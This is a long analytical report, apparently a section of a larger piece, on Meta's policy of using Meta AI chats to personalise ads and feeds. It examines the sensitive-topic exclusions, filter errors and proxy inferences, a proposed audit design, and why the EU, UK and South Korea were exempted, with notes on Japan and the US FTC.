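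Meta's example is someone who buys a tent online and then sees more Reels about camping. Meta gave no example of a changed AI answer. Hypothetically, if the woman in Denver buys boots from a shop that reports the sale to Meta, and later asks Meta AI what to pack for a weekend in the mountains, the assistant might leave boots off the list and suggest gaiters.

This could create a loop. Meta collects the assistant's responses as well as people's prompts, so the suggestion of gaiters would become part of a new interaction that Meta may use for ads. Meta could already use the boot purchase to choose her ads, but her reply could add new information. If she asks what gaiters cost, she reveals a new interest that began with the assistant's suggestion. Meta has not described such a loop, but its policies allow each part of it.

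Meta emphasizes that it is collecting no new data as part of the change, but it did reduce the number of settings for activity reported by other businesses from two to one. "Your activity off Meta technologies" let users disconnect that activity from their accounts, and "Activity information from ad partners" let them decide whether Meta used it to personalize ads. Meta described the two settings as similar and discontinued the first. It renamed the second "Activity from other businesses" and expanded it to cover content other than ads.

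The two old settings differed more than Meta suggested. eWeek pointed out that one controlled whether the activity stayed linked to a person's account, while the other controlled only how Meta used it. Turning off the remaining setting stops Meta from using this activity to personalize ads, feeds and AI answers, but Meta does not promise in its announcement to delete the information or disconnect it from the account.

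The setting also does not stop businesses from sending the data. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites to personalize*, cites a Meta help page to explain that Meta can still receive the data and use it to improve its services. He interprets Meta's terms as including training Meta AI among these uses, but the June announcement does not mention training.

The revised setting applies only to information that other businesses report to Meta. The woman in Denver can use it to stop a shop's record of her boot purchase from influencing her ads, but it does not affect how Meta uses her question about boots.

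## The sensitive topics Meta excludes and what can still be inferred

The woman in Denver cannot stop Meta from using her question about boots, but Meta says that some subjects do not affect anyone's ads. Its October 2025 announcement names seven excluded topics:

- religious views
- sexual orientation
- political views
- health
- racial or ethnic origin
- philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

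Meta wrote that when people talk to Meta AI about topics "such as" these, "as always, we don't use those topics to show them ads." The words "such as" imply that Meta may also exclude other topics, but it names none in the announcement. The list closely follows the special categories of data in European law.

### What the promise covers

Meta promised not to use these topics to show ads, but it did not promise to avoid collecting, reading or storing the conversations. The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* overstated the promise when it reported that Meta would exclude sensitive subjects from "this data collection".

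According to the December version of Meta's Privacy Policy recorded by ConductAtlas, Meta collects chats about these topics too, and employees or contractors manually review some of the information it collects. Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* (2025) says the company keeps sensitive information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or other people's interests. Naidu found that Facebook may also use AI interactions for safety and research and share them with law enforcement. Meta could therefore keep someone's conversation about a miscarriage and have a reviewer read it without breaking its promise about ads.

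The exclusion does not cover recommended posts. Under the December policy, Meta uses information about the seven topics to personalize features, content and recommendations, including the Facebook and Instagram feeds, "but not to show you ads". A person who tells Meta AI about their depression might start to see videos about depression. Some people would welcome that, but others would be upset, particularly if someone else could see their screen.

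An excluded topic could also influence ads through recommended posts. Suppose a man tells Meta AI that he has insomnia, starts to see videos about sleep, and watches several that review mattresses. Mattresses are not an excluded topic, so Meta could then show him mattress ads because he watched those videos, which he would not have seen without the chat. Meta has not said whether it prevents this.

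Its wording also doesn't make clear whether Meta would exclude a whole conversation or only the sensitive part. If the woman in Denver mentions her asthma while asking about boots, the phrase "those topics" suggests that Meta would exclude only the part about asthma. The Privacy Policy also refers to sensitive information that people "choose to provide", which does not clearly include conclusions that Meta's software draws about them.

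### Intimate subjects outside the list

Meta's list of excluded topics doesn't include debt, divorce or grief. If a man asks Meta AI how to tell his children that their parents are separating, Meta may use the conversation to show him ads for lawyers or apartments. Those ads might help him, but an ad for a high-interest loan is much harder to defend when shown to someone who has just said they can't pay the rent.

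Meta treats some of these subjects as sensitive in its rules for advertisers. Meta's *Privacy Violations and Personal Attributes* bars ads that assert or imply certain facts about the person seeing them, including health, religion, a criminal record and a "vulnerable financial status". But this rule applies only to an ad's content. A lender probably could not run an ad reading "Drowning in debt?", but it could run a neutral ad for loans, and the seven excluded topics do not prevent Meta from showing that ad to someone who has asked its assistant about debt.

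Researchers have drawn up broader lists of sensitive topics. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a study of what AI systems should remember about people, has a taxonomy with separate categories for family and close relations and for sensitive career information, such as job searches, poor performance and conflict at work. Someone who uses Meta AI to practice for a job interview might not want a colleague to see ads for recruiters on their screen.

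### What people disclose to chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people disclose sensitive information to chatbots. It examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than 70% contained personally identifiable information, such as names, and almost 15% touched on some other sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use. People also disclosed identifying information during routine tasks, including in 48% of translation requests.

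The 70% figure matters less for Meta, which already knows who most of its users are. The figure also includes the names of characters in stories. The 15% figure is more relevant to sensitive topics, but WildChat's users were unusual. They got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations, and they did not need an account. The researchers warn that this may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing. People who use Meta AI inside Instagram might be more careful, because they are usually logged in to an account their friends can see.

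Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a more natural sample. They paid ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, totaling 1.24 million messages. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information and sorted those into 20 categories. The table compares 12 of the categories with Meta's list. The comparison, in the last column, is this report's, not the study's.

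| Type of disclosure | Share of messages with personal information | Excluded by Meta? |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | No |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | No |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% | Unclear |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% | No |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | No |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | No |
| Physical health | 3.9% | Yes |
| Religion | 3.0% | Yes |
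| Ethnicity and citizenship | 2.4% | Mostly |
| Political views | 1.5% | Yes |
| Mental health | 1.4% | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | Yes |

The categories that match Meta's list add up to about 12% of the messages with personal information, or about 24% if a person's mood counts as health. On this evidence, most of what people reveal about themselves to a chatbot falls outside the excluded topics. Much of it is mild, since "job and education" includes homework as well as layoffs. The study provides no direct evidence about Meta AI, whose users may ask for different things, and its four countries do not include the United States.

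### When the filter makes a mistake

To keep its promise, Meta has to recognize which conversations are about excluded topics. Any filter that does this will miss some sensitive chats, which can then influence ads, and wrongly exclude some harmless ones.

In an example with invented rates, 5% of 1,000,000 chats are about excluded topics. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

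| | Filter excludes the chat | Filter lets the chat through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive chats | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Other chats | 19,000 | 931,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 66,500 | 933,500 | 1,000,000 |

If 5% of chats are sensitive, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly excludes 2% of harmless chats would miss 2,500 sensitive chats in every million. If a billion people each had one chat a month, it would miss 2.5 million a month. About 29% of the chats it excluded would be harmless, because harmless chats are so much more common.

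The 5% rate is plausible because messages on subjects that match Meta's list make up about 4% of all messages in Zaman and Garimella's data. The two error rates are guesses, since Meta does not publish figures for its filter in the announcement or the Privacy Policy.

Meta can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A stricter filter might catch 99% of sensitive chats and miss only 500, but if its false-alarm rate rose to 5%, it would exclude 47,500 harmless ones. Those chats have advertising value, so false alarms cost Meta revenue, while users suffer most of the harm from misses. This gives Meta a reason to set the filter too loosely, although bad publicity and the risk of legal action discourage this.

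Some errors are hard to avoid because people disagree about what belongs to a topic. One WildChat user wrote that they felt lonely because their parents were divorcing, and the researchers' labels put this under emotions and mental health. Meta's filter might treat it as health, which is excluded, or as family life, which is not. A question about contraception could be medical or about shopping. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that companies would use questions about sexual and reproductive health to target ads. The paper notes that it remains unclear how Meta will enforce its topic exclusions.

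Fiction also makes it harder to identify sensitive disclosures. Someone who asks for help with a novel about a priest with cancer has mentioned religion and health without disclosing anything about themselves. Mireshghallah and colleagues found such storytelling common in WildChat and concluded that software would have difficulty telling invented details from real ones.

Their own labels give a rough idea of how accurately a model can detect sensitive topics. They used GPT-4 to find the topics, checked 20 positive results for each by hand, and found that 87% were correct on average, after dropping one topic that scored below 70%. They didn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed, because nobody checked the ones it had passed as harmless. Newer models would probably do better.

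Hayden Davis, a legal fellow at EPIC, doubts that Meta can filter out sensitive topics reliably. In The Record's *Privacy advocates see risk in new Meta policy that uses AI chats*, he argued that AI companies' claims to filter sensitive content perfectly are hard to believe when they also call safety rules unworkable because chatbots are so unpredictable. The comparison is a little unfair, because sorting conversations by subject is easier than controlling everything a chatbot might say. But Meta declined to answer its critics in the article and pointed to its original announcement, which doesn't describe the filter.

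OpenAI has a similar rule. Its documentation indicates that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information to memory unless a user asks. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) nevertheless reports special-category data in the ChatGPT memories of 54% of its participants and health information in those of 35%, though some may have asked ChatGPT to save it. The study concerns ChatGPT's memory, not Meta's ads, but it is a good reason not to treat a company's description of a filter as proof that the filter works.

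### When a permitted topic reveals an excluded one

Even a filter that recognized every sensitive chat would let through proxies, which are permitted pieces of information that correlate with an excluded fact. For example, an interest in baby products often correlates with pregnancy.

In another example with invented numbers, 200 of 10,000 women are pregnant. In one month, 30% of the pregnant women (60) and 1% of the others (98) ask an assistant about strollers. Of the 158 women who ask, 38% are pregnant, compared with 2% of the whole group. None of them mentions a pregnancy, and a question about strollers is about shopping, so the filter would not exclude these conversations.

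Meta's ad system could learn from past behavior that people who ask about strollers often click on ads for prenatal vitamins, without needing to infer that any of these women was pregnant. Meta could then truthfully say that it had not used a conversation about health to show the ad. That would probably not reassure a woman who had told nobody about her pregnancy, and the ad would puzzle the one who was buying a gift for her sister.

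Arielle Garcia, chief operating officer of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, suggested in The Record that Meta might withhold a person's diabetes diagnosis but still pass on a signal that they had discussed World Diabetes Day.

Meta has acted against this kind of proxy before. Potter (2022) quotes a notice in which the company said that from 19 January 2022 it would remove targeting options on subjects that people "may perceive as sensitive", such as "World Diabetes Day", "Chemotherapy", "same-sex marriage" and "Catholic Church". The words "as always" in the 2025 announcement are hard to accept without qualification, because advertisers could target people by their interest in chemotherapy until 2022, and South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta in 2024 over its use of sensitive information in advertising. Meta could reply that an interest in a subject is different from a fact about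 a person, but advertisers can still use the interest as a proxy for the fact.

Even if Meta removes a targeting option, its own models may still learn the same connection. Meta can easily delete one obvious proxy from a list, but it probably can't find every combination of harmless interests that points to an illness. It could instead limit the resulting ads, such as those for diabetes treatments, however the system selected them, but then people who want to see them would lose them too.

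Garcia also asked whether Meta might use sensitive information from chats to tailor the ads themselves, for instance by featuring people of the viewer's race or gender. Meta's list of excluded topics includes race but not gender.

### What remains after the sensitive messages are gone

Zaman and Garimella tested something close to the proxy problem. They removed every message in which Llama 3.3, a Meta model, detected an explicit statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to guess the age group, gender and country of 1,057 people from their remaining messages.

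They scored the guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The score rises when a model finds the members of each group and falls when it puts people in the wrong one. For comparison, the table also gives the score for always guessing the most common group.

| Attribute | Most common group every time | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

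Correct guesses about country and gender were typically stable after the first 5% of a person's messages. Removing what people said about themselves did not remove the information.

But the guesses were unreliable for some groups. The model recognized only half of the women as women, often because it associated technical questions with men, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. Some of the correct guesses were also easy, since a chat history written in Portuguese points to Brazil. An ad system with the same accuracy would expose some people and show others ads meant for somebody else.

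Meta's list of excluded topics does not include age, gender or country, which Meta usually knows anyway. In a smaller test that comes closer to the excluded topics, the researchers tried to infer religion and voting preference for 212 of the Indian participants, whose Google and YouTube histories they also had. The scores from ChatGPT histories were 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference. If the group was 80% Hindu, roughly the national share, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71 for religion. Without knowing the group's actual makeup, it is hard to say how much the model inferred about religion from the chats.

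The same test is relevant to Meta's claim that a chat is just another signal. YouTube searches revealed religion better than chats did, with a score of 0.83, and Google searches were better for gender and income. Chats were best for age, education and voting preference. Chats therefore add something that other records lack, though the results don't support the idea that they are uniquely revealing about every subject.

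Chats can also reveal personality, which Meta's list leaves out. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. The users lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and took a standard personality test, according to Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026). The researchers trained a small language model to sort people into three levels on each of five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness.

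The model beat chance in several cases, but not all. When it used chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, as it would be for random guesses among three equal groups, the model would have been right about 48% of the time. That is too weak to say much about one person, but it could still be worth money to an advertiser who wants to show different versions of an ad to outgoing and shy people. The researchers warn that others could misuse such knowledge to influence behavior.

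Both studies used ChatGPT histories, so they show what someone with such records could infer. Neither shows that Meta makes these inferences from chats or that the inferences affect its ads.

### A test of the promise

No independent researcher appears to have published a test of whether chats about excluded topics change the ads that Meta shows. In a related study, *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots, recorded where the data went, and found that 17 of them shared information with at least one other company. Their method detects data sent to third parties, so it would not detect Meta using a chat within its own ad system.

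A paired-account test could answer much of the question. Researchers would create pairs of new accounts with the same stated age, city and interests. In each pair, they would randomly choose one account and use it to tell Meta AI that its owner has type 2 diabetes. They would use the other for a conversation of the same length about houseplants. They would then scroll through Instagram on both accounts for the same amount of time each day, and people who did not know which account was which would count the diabetes-related ads.

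Two more groups of matched accounts would make the results easier to interpret. The first group would ask about hiking boots. If its boot ads did not increase, the test would be too weak to detect an effect that Meta openly describes, and finding no change in diabetes ads would mean little. The second group would ask about low-sugar recipes and World Diabetes Day without mentioning a diagnosis. If diabetes ads increased for this group but not for the accounts that disclosed a diagnosis, the filter would be excluding direct statements but not proxies.

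In the first round, the accounts should not click on posts or linger over them. Meta may use a diagnosis to recommend posts, and reactions to those posts could change the ads. A second round could allow such reactions and measure their indirect effect on the ads.

If 2% of the ads shown to the houseplant accounts concerned diabetes, researchers would need about 3,800 ads in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% in the other group, at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because ads shown to the same account are not independent of each other. They would also have to repeat the test with other excluded topics and different phrasings, because a filter that catches questions about diabetes might miss one about union dues.

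*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that fake accounts, or "sock puppets," allow controlled tests of cause and effect but often behave too predictably to resemble real people. The paper proposes having AI agents run the accounts to make their behavior more varied. Even so, a new account lacks the history Meta has on a long-standing user, so chats might affect it more than they would affect most people.

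Meta could use its own records to check more directly whether chats that its filter excluded still reached the ad models. It could also have reviewers label a random sample of the chats that the filter let through, to measure how often it misses a sensitive conversation. Outsiders cannot measure that rate by watching ads.

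## Why the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea were left out

Meta gave no reason in its announcement for leaving anyone out of the December 2025 policy. It said only that the changes would apply "in most regions" and that it hoped to offer them "everywhere soon", without naming an excluded country or a law. Press reports did name the excluded places, and Hersey and Figueiredo wrote the day after the announcement that users in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea were "initially excluded".

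MediaPost's *Meta To Sell Targeted Ads Based On User Interactions With Chatbot* attributed the exemptions to stricter privacy laws, and the French technology site Génération-NT attributed them to rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Neither identified the specific rule that prevented Meta from applying the policy in these places.

Strict laws are probably part of the reason, but they can't be the only one, since Brazil has a privacy law modeled on the GDPR and the reports list no exemption for it. Earlier disputes may also have influenced Meta's choice. By October 2025, a regulator, court or claimant in each of the three excluded places had challenged how Meta personalizes ads, and Meta had paid fines, changed its service or settled. Meta has not explained the exclusions, so this explanation is an inference from the timing.

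### The legal basis for ads in the EU

The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. Meta has relied on three of them for personalized ads: the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract with the person, and the company's "legitimate interests", provided that the person's own interests do not outweigh them.

| Legal basis | When Meta relied on it in the EU | How a user can stop the use |
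|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 2018 to April 2023 | Object to direct marketing |
| Legitimate interests | April to November 2023 | Object to direct marketing |
| Consent | Since November 2023 | Withdraw consent |

Regulators and judges forced Meta to move from one legal basis on this list to the next. In January 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin, rejected the contract basis and fined the company €390 million.

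The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered all three bases in July 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). The case began with a German competition authority's order against combining Facebook data with data from Meta's other services and from outside websites. The court held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and it doubted that personalized content met that test. It also held that people who use a free social network cannot reasonably expect its operator to use their data for personalized ads without their consent. People must be free to refuse consent without giving up the service altogether, although the company may offer an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

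Meta could start using a Denver woman's chatbot question about boots for ads by sending her a notice and waiting ten weeks. If she lived in Dublin, Meta would have to ask her first, and she could say no and stay on Instagram.

The right to object, in Article 21 of the GDPR, is the rule that conflicts most directly with a policy that has no opt-out. A person can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. The person does not have to give a reason, and the company cannot argue that its own interests matter more. This right applies whether the company relies on a contract or on legitimate interests, and a company that relies on consent must let people withdraw it. No legal basis would therefore let Meta tell EU users that they cannot opt out, as it told MLex about users elsewhere.

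The consent requirement is a bigger obstacle in practice. Meta could satisfy the right to object by adding an opt-out, but after the 2023 judgment an opt-out alone would not meet the consent requirement.

### Sensitive details and time limits

The GDPR also bans processing special-category data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is explicit consent. Meta's promise not to use such topics to show ads would not solve this problem in the EU, because Meta still uses them to recommend posts under the December 2025 policy.

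The 2023 judgment also makes mixed data difficult to use. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A conversation about boots that mentions asthma might be such a set. Meta could reply that its filter separates the two, but it would have to show that the filter does so early and reliably enough.

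In an earlier case from Lithuania (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned the publication of a spouse's name, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, questions about strollers could count as health data if Meta used them to infer a pregnancy.

A second judgment against Meta, *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-446/21), limits how much data it can use. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained that he received ads aimed at gay people. In October 2024, the court held that Meta may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted ads without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The ruling rests on data minimization, the principle that a company should use only the data it needs, which applies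 whichever legal basis the company chooses. An EU version of the chat policy would therefore need a limit on how long a conversation can influence ads, and Meta's announcement contains none.

### The Digital Markets Act and the new choice of ads

The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to get users' consent before combining personal data from one of their main services with data from another. The European Commission, which enforces the act, counts Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Meta's advertising business as separate services. If Meta used a WhatsApp conversation with Meta AI to choose an Instagram ad, it would be combining data across services. Even a chat inside Instagram could fall under the rule if the advertising business used it.

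Outside the exempted regions, Meta treats linking accounts in Accounts Center as sufficient grounds for moving such data between apps. In the EU, linking two accounts to make signing in easier would probably not be enough, because the Digital Markets Act requires a specific choice about combining data.

Meta has already been fined under this rule. From November 2023, it gave EU users a choice between paying a monthly subscription for a service without ads and letting Meta combine their data for personalized ads. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million after concluding that this did not give users a real alternative that used less data and was of equivalent quality, according to Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026). Meta appealed in July 2025, and the case was still open a year later.

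The Commission could also have imposed daily fines. Reuters (2025) reported on 8 December that Meta had avoided them by pledging to use less personal data for ads. According to Reporter.gr's *Meta*, the pledge lets users either consent to sharing all their data and see fully personalized ads, or share less data and see less personalized ones. The Commission said it would ask Meta and others for evidence of the pledge's effect and of how many people chose each option.

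Meta introduced the new option in January 2026. For people who choose it, Meta selects less personalized ads based on what they view during the current session and basic details such as age, location and gender. Meta estimates that this takes 90% less data than full personalization. By late October, according to Infobae, neither Meta nor the Commission had published how many people had chosen the option.

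If Meta brings the chat policy to the EU, the policy will probably have to fit into this choice. A lasting record of interests from chats would be hard to reconcile with ads that depend mainly on the current session. People who chose full personalization have agreed to share more, but consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed. If they chose it before Meta told them it would use their chats, their consent might not cover those chats.

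Meta has a financial reason to want more data in Europe. Its European advertising revenue grew 18% in the third quarter of 2026, to $14.23 billion, compared with 33% growth in the United States and Canada. Dominic Ball, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, believes the less personalized ad option is contributing to the slowdown. Chief financial officer Susan Li warned in July that the option could further slow growth, but in October she did not explicitly attribute the slowdown to it.

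Meta introduced less personalized ads in the EU only a month after it began using chats for ads in the United States, so this gap does not measure the value of chats.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so people there have the same right to object to direct marketing. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, sued Meta in 2022 after it refused to stop using her data to target ads. Meta argued that its ads were not direct marketing, because advertisers aimed them at groups of at least 100 people rather than individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, intervened in the case and argued that targeted online ads are direct marketing.

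In March 2025, shortly before the trial, Meta settled and agreed to stop using O'Carroll's data to target ads at her. The settlement binds only the two parties, and Meta did not accept her claims. Meta could still use its argument about groups of 100 in another case, because no judge ruled on it. But a policy with no opt-out would have encouraged other users to bring the same case, and the regulator's opinion was already on record.

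On 26 September 2025, Meta announced that people in the UK would be able to pay for Facebook and Instagram without ads, starting at £2.99 a month on the web. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, welcomed the plan because Meta would no longer make targeted ads part of its standard terms, a practice the ICO considered incompatible with UK law. Meta announced the chat policy five days later. If the policy had covered the UK, Meta would have imposed a new use of data for ads just after the regulator had praised it for offering a choice.

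UK law is looser than EU law in some ways. The two judgments against Meta came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider them but need not follow them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also names direct marketing as an example of processing that may serve a company's legitimate interests. A policy with an opt-out might therefore have a better chance of being lawful in the UK than in the EU, but the right to object would still rule out Meta's policy in its present form.

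### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act generally requires a company to get consent for uses of personal data beyond those needed to provide its service. When it asks, the company must distinguish required uses from optional ones, and it may not refuse service to someone who declines the optional ones. It needs separate consent for sensitive information, such as political views or health.

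South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has enforced these rules against Meta's advertising twice. In September 2022 it fined the company about 30.8 billion won for using people's activity on other websites and apps for personalized ads without valid consent. A Seoul court upheld the fine in January 2025.

In November 2024 the commission fined Meta another 21.6 billion won, about $15 million at the time, over sensitive data. It found that Meta had collected details such as religion, political views and same-sex marriages from the profiles of about 980,000 South Korean Facebook users between July 2018 and March 2022, and that about 4,000 advertisers had used the information. Meta had also analyzed the pages people liked and the ads they clicked to create advertising topics, including ones related to particular religions, transgender people and North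 Korean defectors.

Neither fine concerned chatbots, but the South Korean one is a poor precedent for Meta's argument that a chat is just another signal, like a liked page. The regulator had imposed it less than a year earlier over what Meta did with liked pages.

### Whether the exemptions still hold

All three exemptions appear to remain in place in December 2026, as Meta has made no known announcement ending any of them. The evidence is limited, because Meta's announcement of the policy did not list the exempt countries either. Génération-NT, writing after the policy took effect, described users in the three places as protected "for now". Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* also reports that Meta "simply excluded" them.

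The same analysis contrasts Meta's approach with another change, which extended the use of personal data for AI training to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong and let people there opt out manually. Meta could have taken a similar approach to using chats for ads. Excluding some places instead kept the rule simple everywhere else and avoided creating an opt-out that Americans could ask for too.

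These exemptions may be temporary, since Meta has delayed products in Europe before and released them later. It launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after launching it in the United States. In June 2024 it paused plans to bring Meta AI to Europe after the Irish regulator raised concerns about AI training, then launched a limited version there in March 2025.

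It is also unclear exactly which countries are exempt. If Meta left out the EU for legal reasons, it probably also left out Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are not EU members but where the GDPR applies. Press reports mention only the EU, however. The exemption also covers only personalization. Since May 2025, Meta has trained its models on EU adults' conversations with Meta AI, though people can use a form to object.

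### What Meta told the Japanese government

Japan received no exemption, and its government has asked Meta about the policy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) monitors how large online advertising companies handle user data. In 2026 it questioned Google, Meta, LY Corporation (the owner of LINE and Yahoo! Japan) and, for the first time, TikTok. It published Meta's written answers in *2026年度ヒアリングシート* (2026), and on 19 August it released an overview of all four companies' replies, *利用者情報の取扱いに関するモニタリング（2026年度）事業者回答概要* (2026).

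Meta confirmed in its answers that the December 2025 policy, including the exclusion of sensitive topics from ad targeting, applies to users in Japan.

Meta also wrote that it uses interactions with Meta AI to personalize ads for users aged 18 and over. Its October 2025 announcement had no such age limit, so this is the clearest indication so far that Meta keeps teenagers' chats out of its ad systems. But Meta did not say outright that it excludes younger users' chats, and the passage of its Privacy Policy that it quoted in support does not mention age. The statement also covers only ads, so Meta could still use a 15-year-old's chats to recommend posts.

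The ministry asked whether people could opt out of targeted ads connected with chatbots. Meta began its reply by restating the question as it understood it, but left out the part about opting out. In its overview, the ministry recorded that Meta had not answered this part and listed it as a follow-up question for both Meta and LY Corporation.

The ministry also planned to ask all four companies whether their AI ever infers sensitive information from data that is not sensitive. Its smartphone privacy guidelines advise companies not to predict sensitive facts through profiling, and to obtain individual consent if they do. The guidelines classify this as desirable rather than a basic requirement, so a company that ignores the advice has not necessarily broken the law.

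During the review, Meta also told the ministry that it tracks how often people open its privacy policy, how long they spend on it and which sections they view. The other three companies do not measure how well users understand their policies. Meta may therefore know how many people opened the revised policy in late 2025 and reached the passage on AI, but the overview includes no figures.

MLex's *Google, Meta, TikTok face Japan scrutiny over data use for ads* (2026) reported in August that the companies faced further scrutiny. 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026) reported the results on 9 November. The ministry's expert panel confirmed that Meta uses adults' chats for ads. Google and TikTok said they do not, while LY Corporation was considering it.

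The panel also found that none of the four companies automatically deletes a person's data when that person refuses to let it be used for ads. People can ask Meta to delete information through its Privacy Center, but this can take up to 90 days. The panel urged the ministry to find out soon how companies use personal data in AI training and advertising, and not to limit future checks to digital ads.

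This was a review, not an enforcement case. The ministry works mainly through written questions and passes its results to the economy ministry, which oversees the law on platform transparency. Companies can keep some answers confidential, as Meta did with part of its reply about chatbots. A panel member suggested that some of Meta's confidential answers did not need to be secret. The ministry checked, was told they involved trade secrets or competitive information, and left them unpublished.

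Japan's main privacy law helps explain why Meta could include the country. The law requires a company to specify its purposes for using personal data, and to get consent for collecting sensitive data and for most transfers to other companies. It does not generally require consent before a company uses its own customers' data to choose ads. Meta can therefore do much of what it plans in Japan by updating its policy and telling people about the change.

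### Brazil, Canada, Australia and India

The press reports mention no exemption for these four countries, and no regulator there is known to have ruled on the December 2025 policy. Each country has rules or past cases that could be relevant to the policy.

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the suspension the following month, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object. That dispute wasn't about ads, but the authority could raise similar objections to an ad policy that people cannot refuse.

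In a published position, Canada's privacy commissioner accepts opt-out consent for behavioral advertising under certain conditions. People must be able to opt out easily, and the information should not be sensitive. The December 2025 policy doesn't appear to meet the first condition, since Ads Preferences does not let people opt out.

Australia's privacy principles require many companies that use personal information for direct marketing to offer a simple way to opt out. The regulator's guidance lists ads shown to a logged-in social media user as an example of direct marketing. Meta could dispute that such ads are direct marketing, as it did in the O'Carroll case. Meta has previously given Australians fewer choices than Europeans. In September 2024, a Meta executive told a Senate inquiry that the company did not offer Australians the opt-out from AI training that it offered in the EU.

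In November 2024, India's competition regulator fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy and barred WhatsApp from sharing user data with other Meta companies for ads for five years. A year later, a tribunal removed the ban but kept the fine, and then clarified that users must still have a choice about sharing data for advertising. That requirement could affect Meta AI on WhatsApp, because chats with it can influence ads elsewhere if users link their accounts. India also has a general data protection law based largely on consent, but its main obligations do not take effect until 2027.

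## The FTC's warning about quietly changed terms

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the main federal limit on what Meta does with Americans' chats is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 13 February 2024, FTC staff published a blog post on how Section 5 applies to companies that loosen their privacy terms to get more data for AI. Meta's critics accuse it of something similar, although the details differ.

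### The staff post of February 2024

The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* describes a conflict of interest. Companies that develop AI always want more data, and their users may be the easiest source of it, but many of these companies have promised to protect users' privacy. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training*, the FTC staff wrote that a company might be tempted to rewrite its privacy policy so that the promise no longer restricts it. The company might do this quietly to avoid a backlash.

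*@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (The Trichordist, 2025) quotes the FTC staff's main conclusion that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to adopt "more permissive data practices" and to tell consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy". The company hides such an amendment from users and applies its looser terms to data they provided under stricter ones.

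The staff's two examples of more permissive practices were sharing data with third parties and using it to train AI. Choosing ads from chats is neither of these, but the phrase is broad enough to cover it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024), a law-firm commentary, interpreted the post to mean that simply updating a privacy policy might not give users enough notice.

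The post did not create any new duties. Guidance documents do not bind anyone outside the executive branch, as the think tank TechFreedom noted in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026). If the FTC sued a company, it would still have to prove that the company violated Section 5. The staff supported their warning with two earlier cases, against Gateway Learning and 1Health, which are a better guide than the post to what the FTC might do.

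### The tests for deception and unfairness

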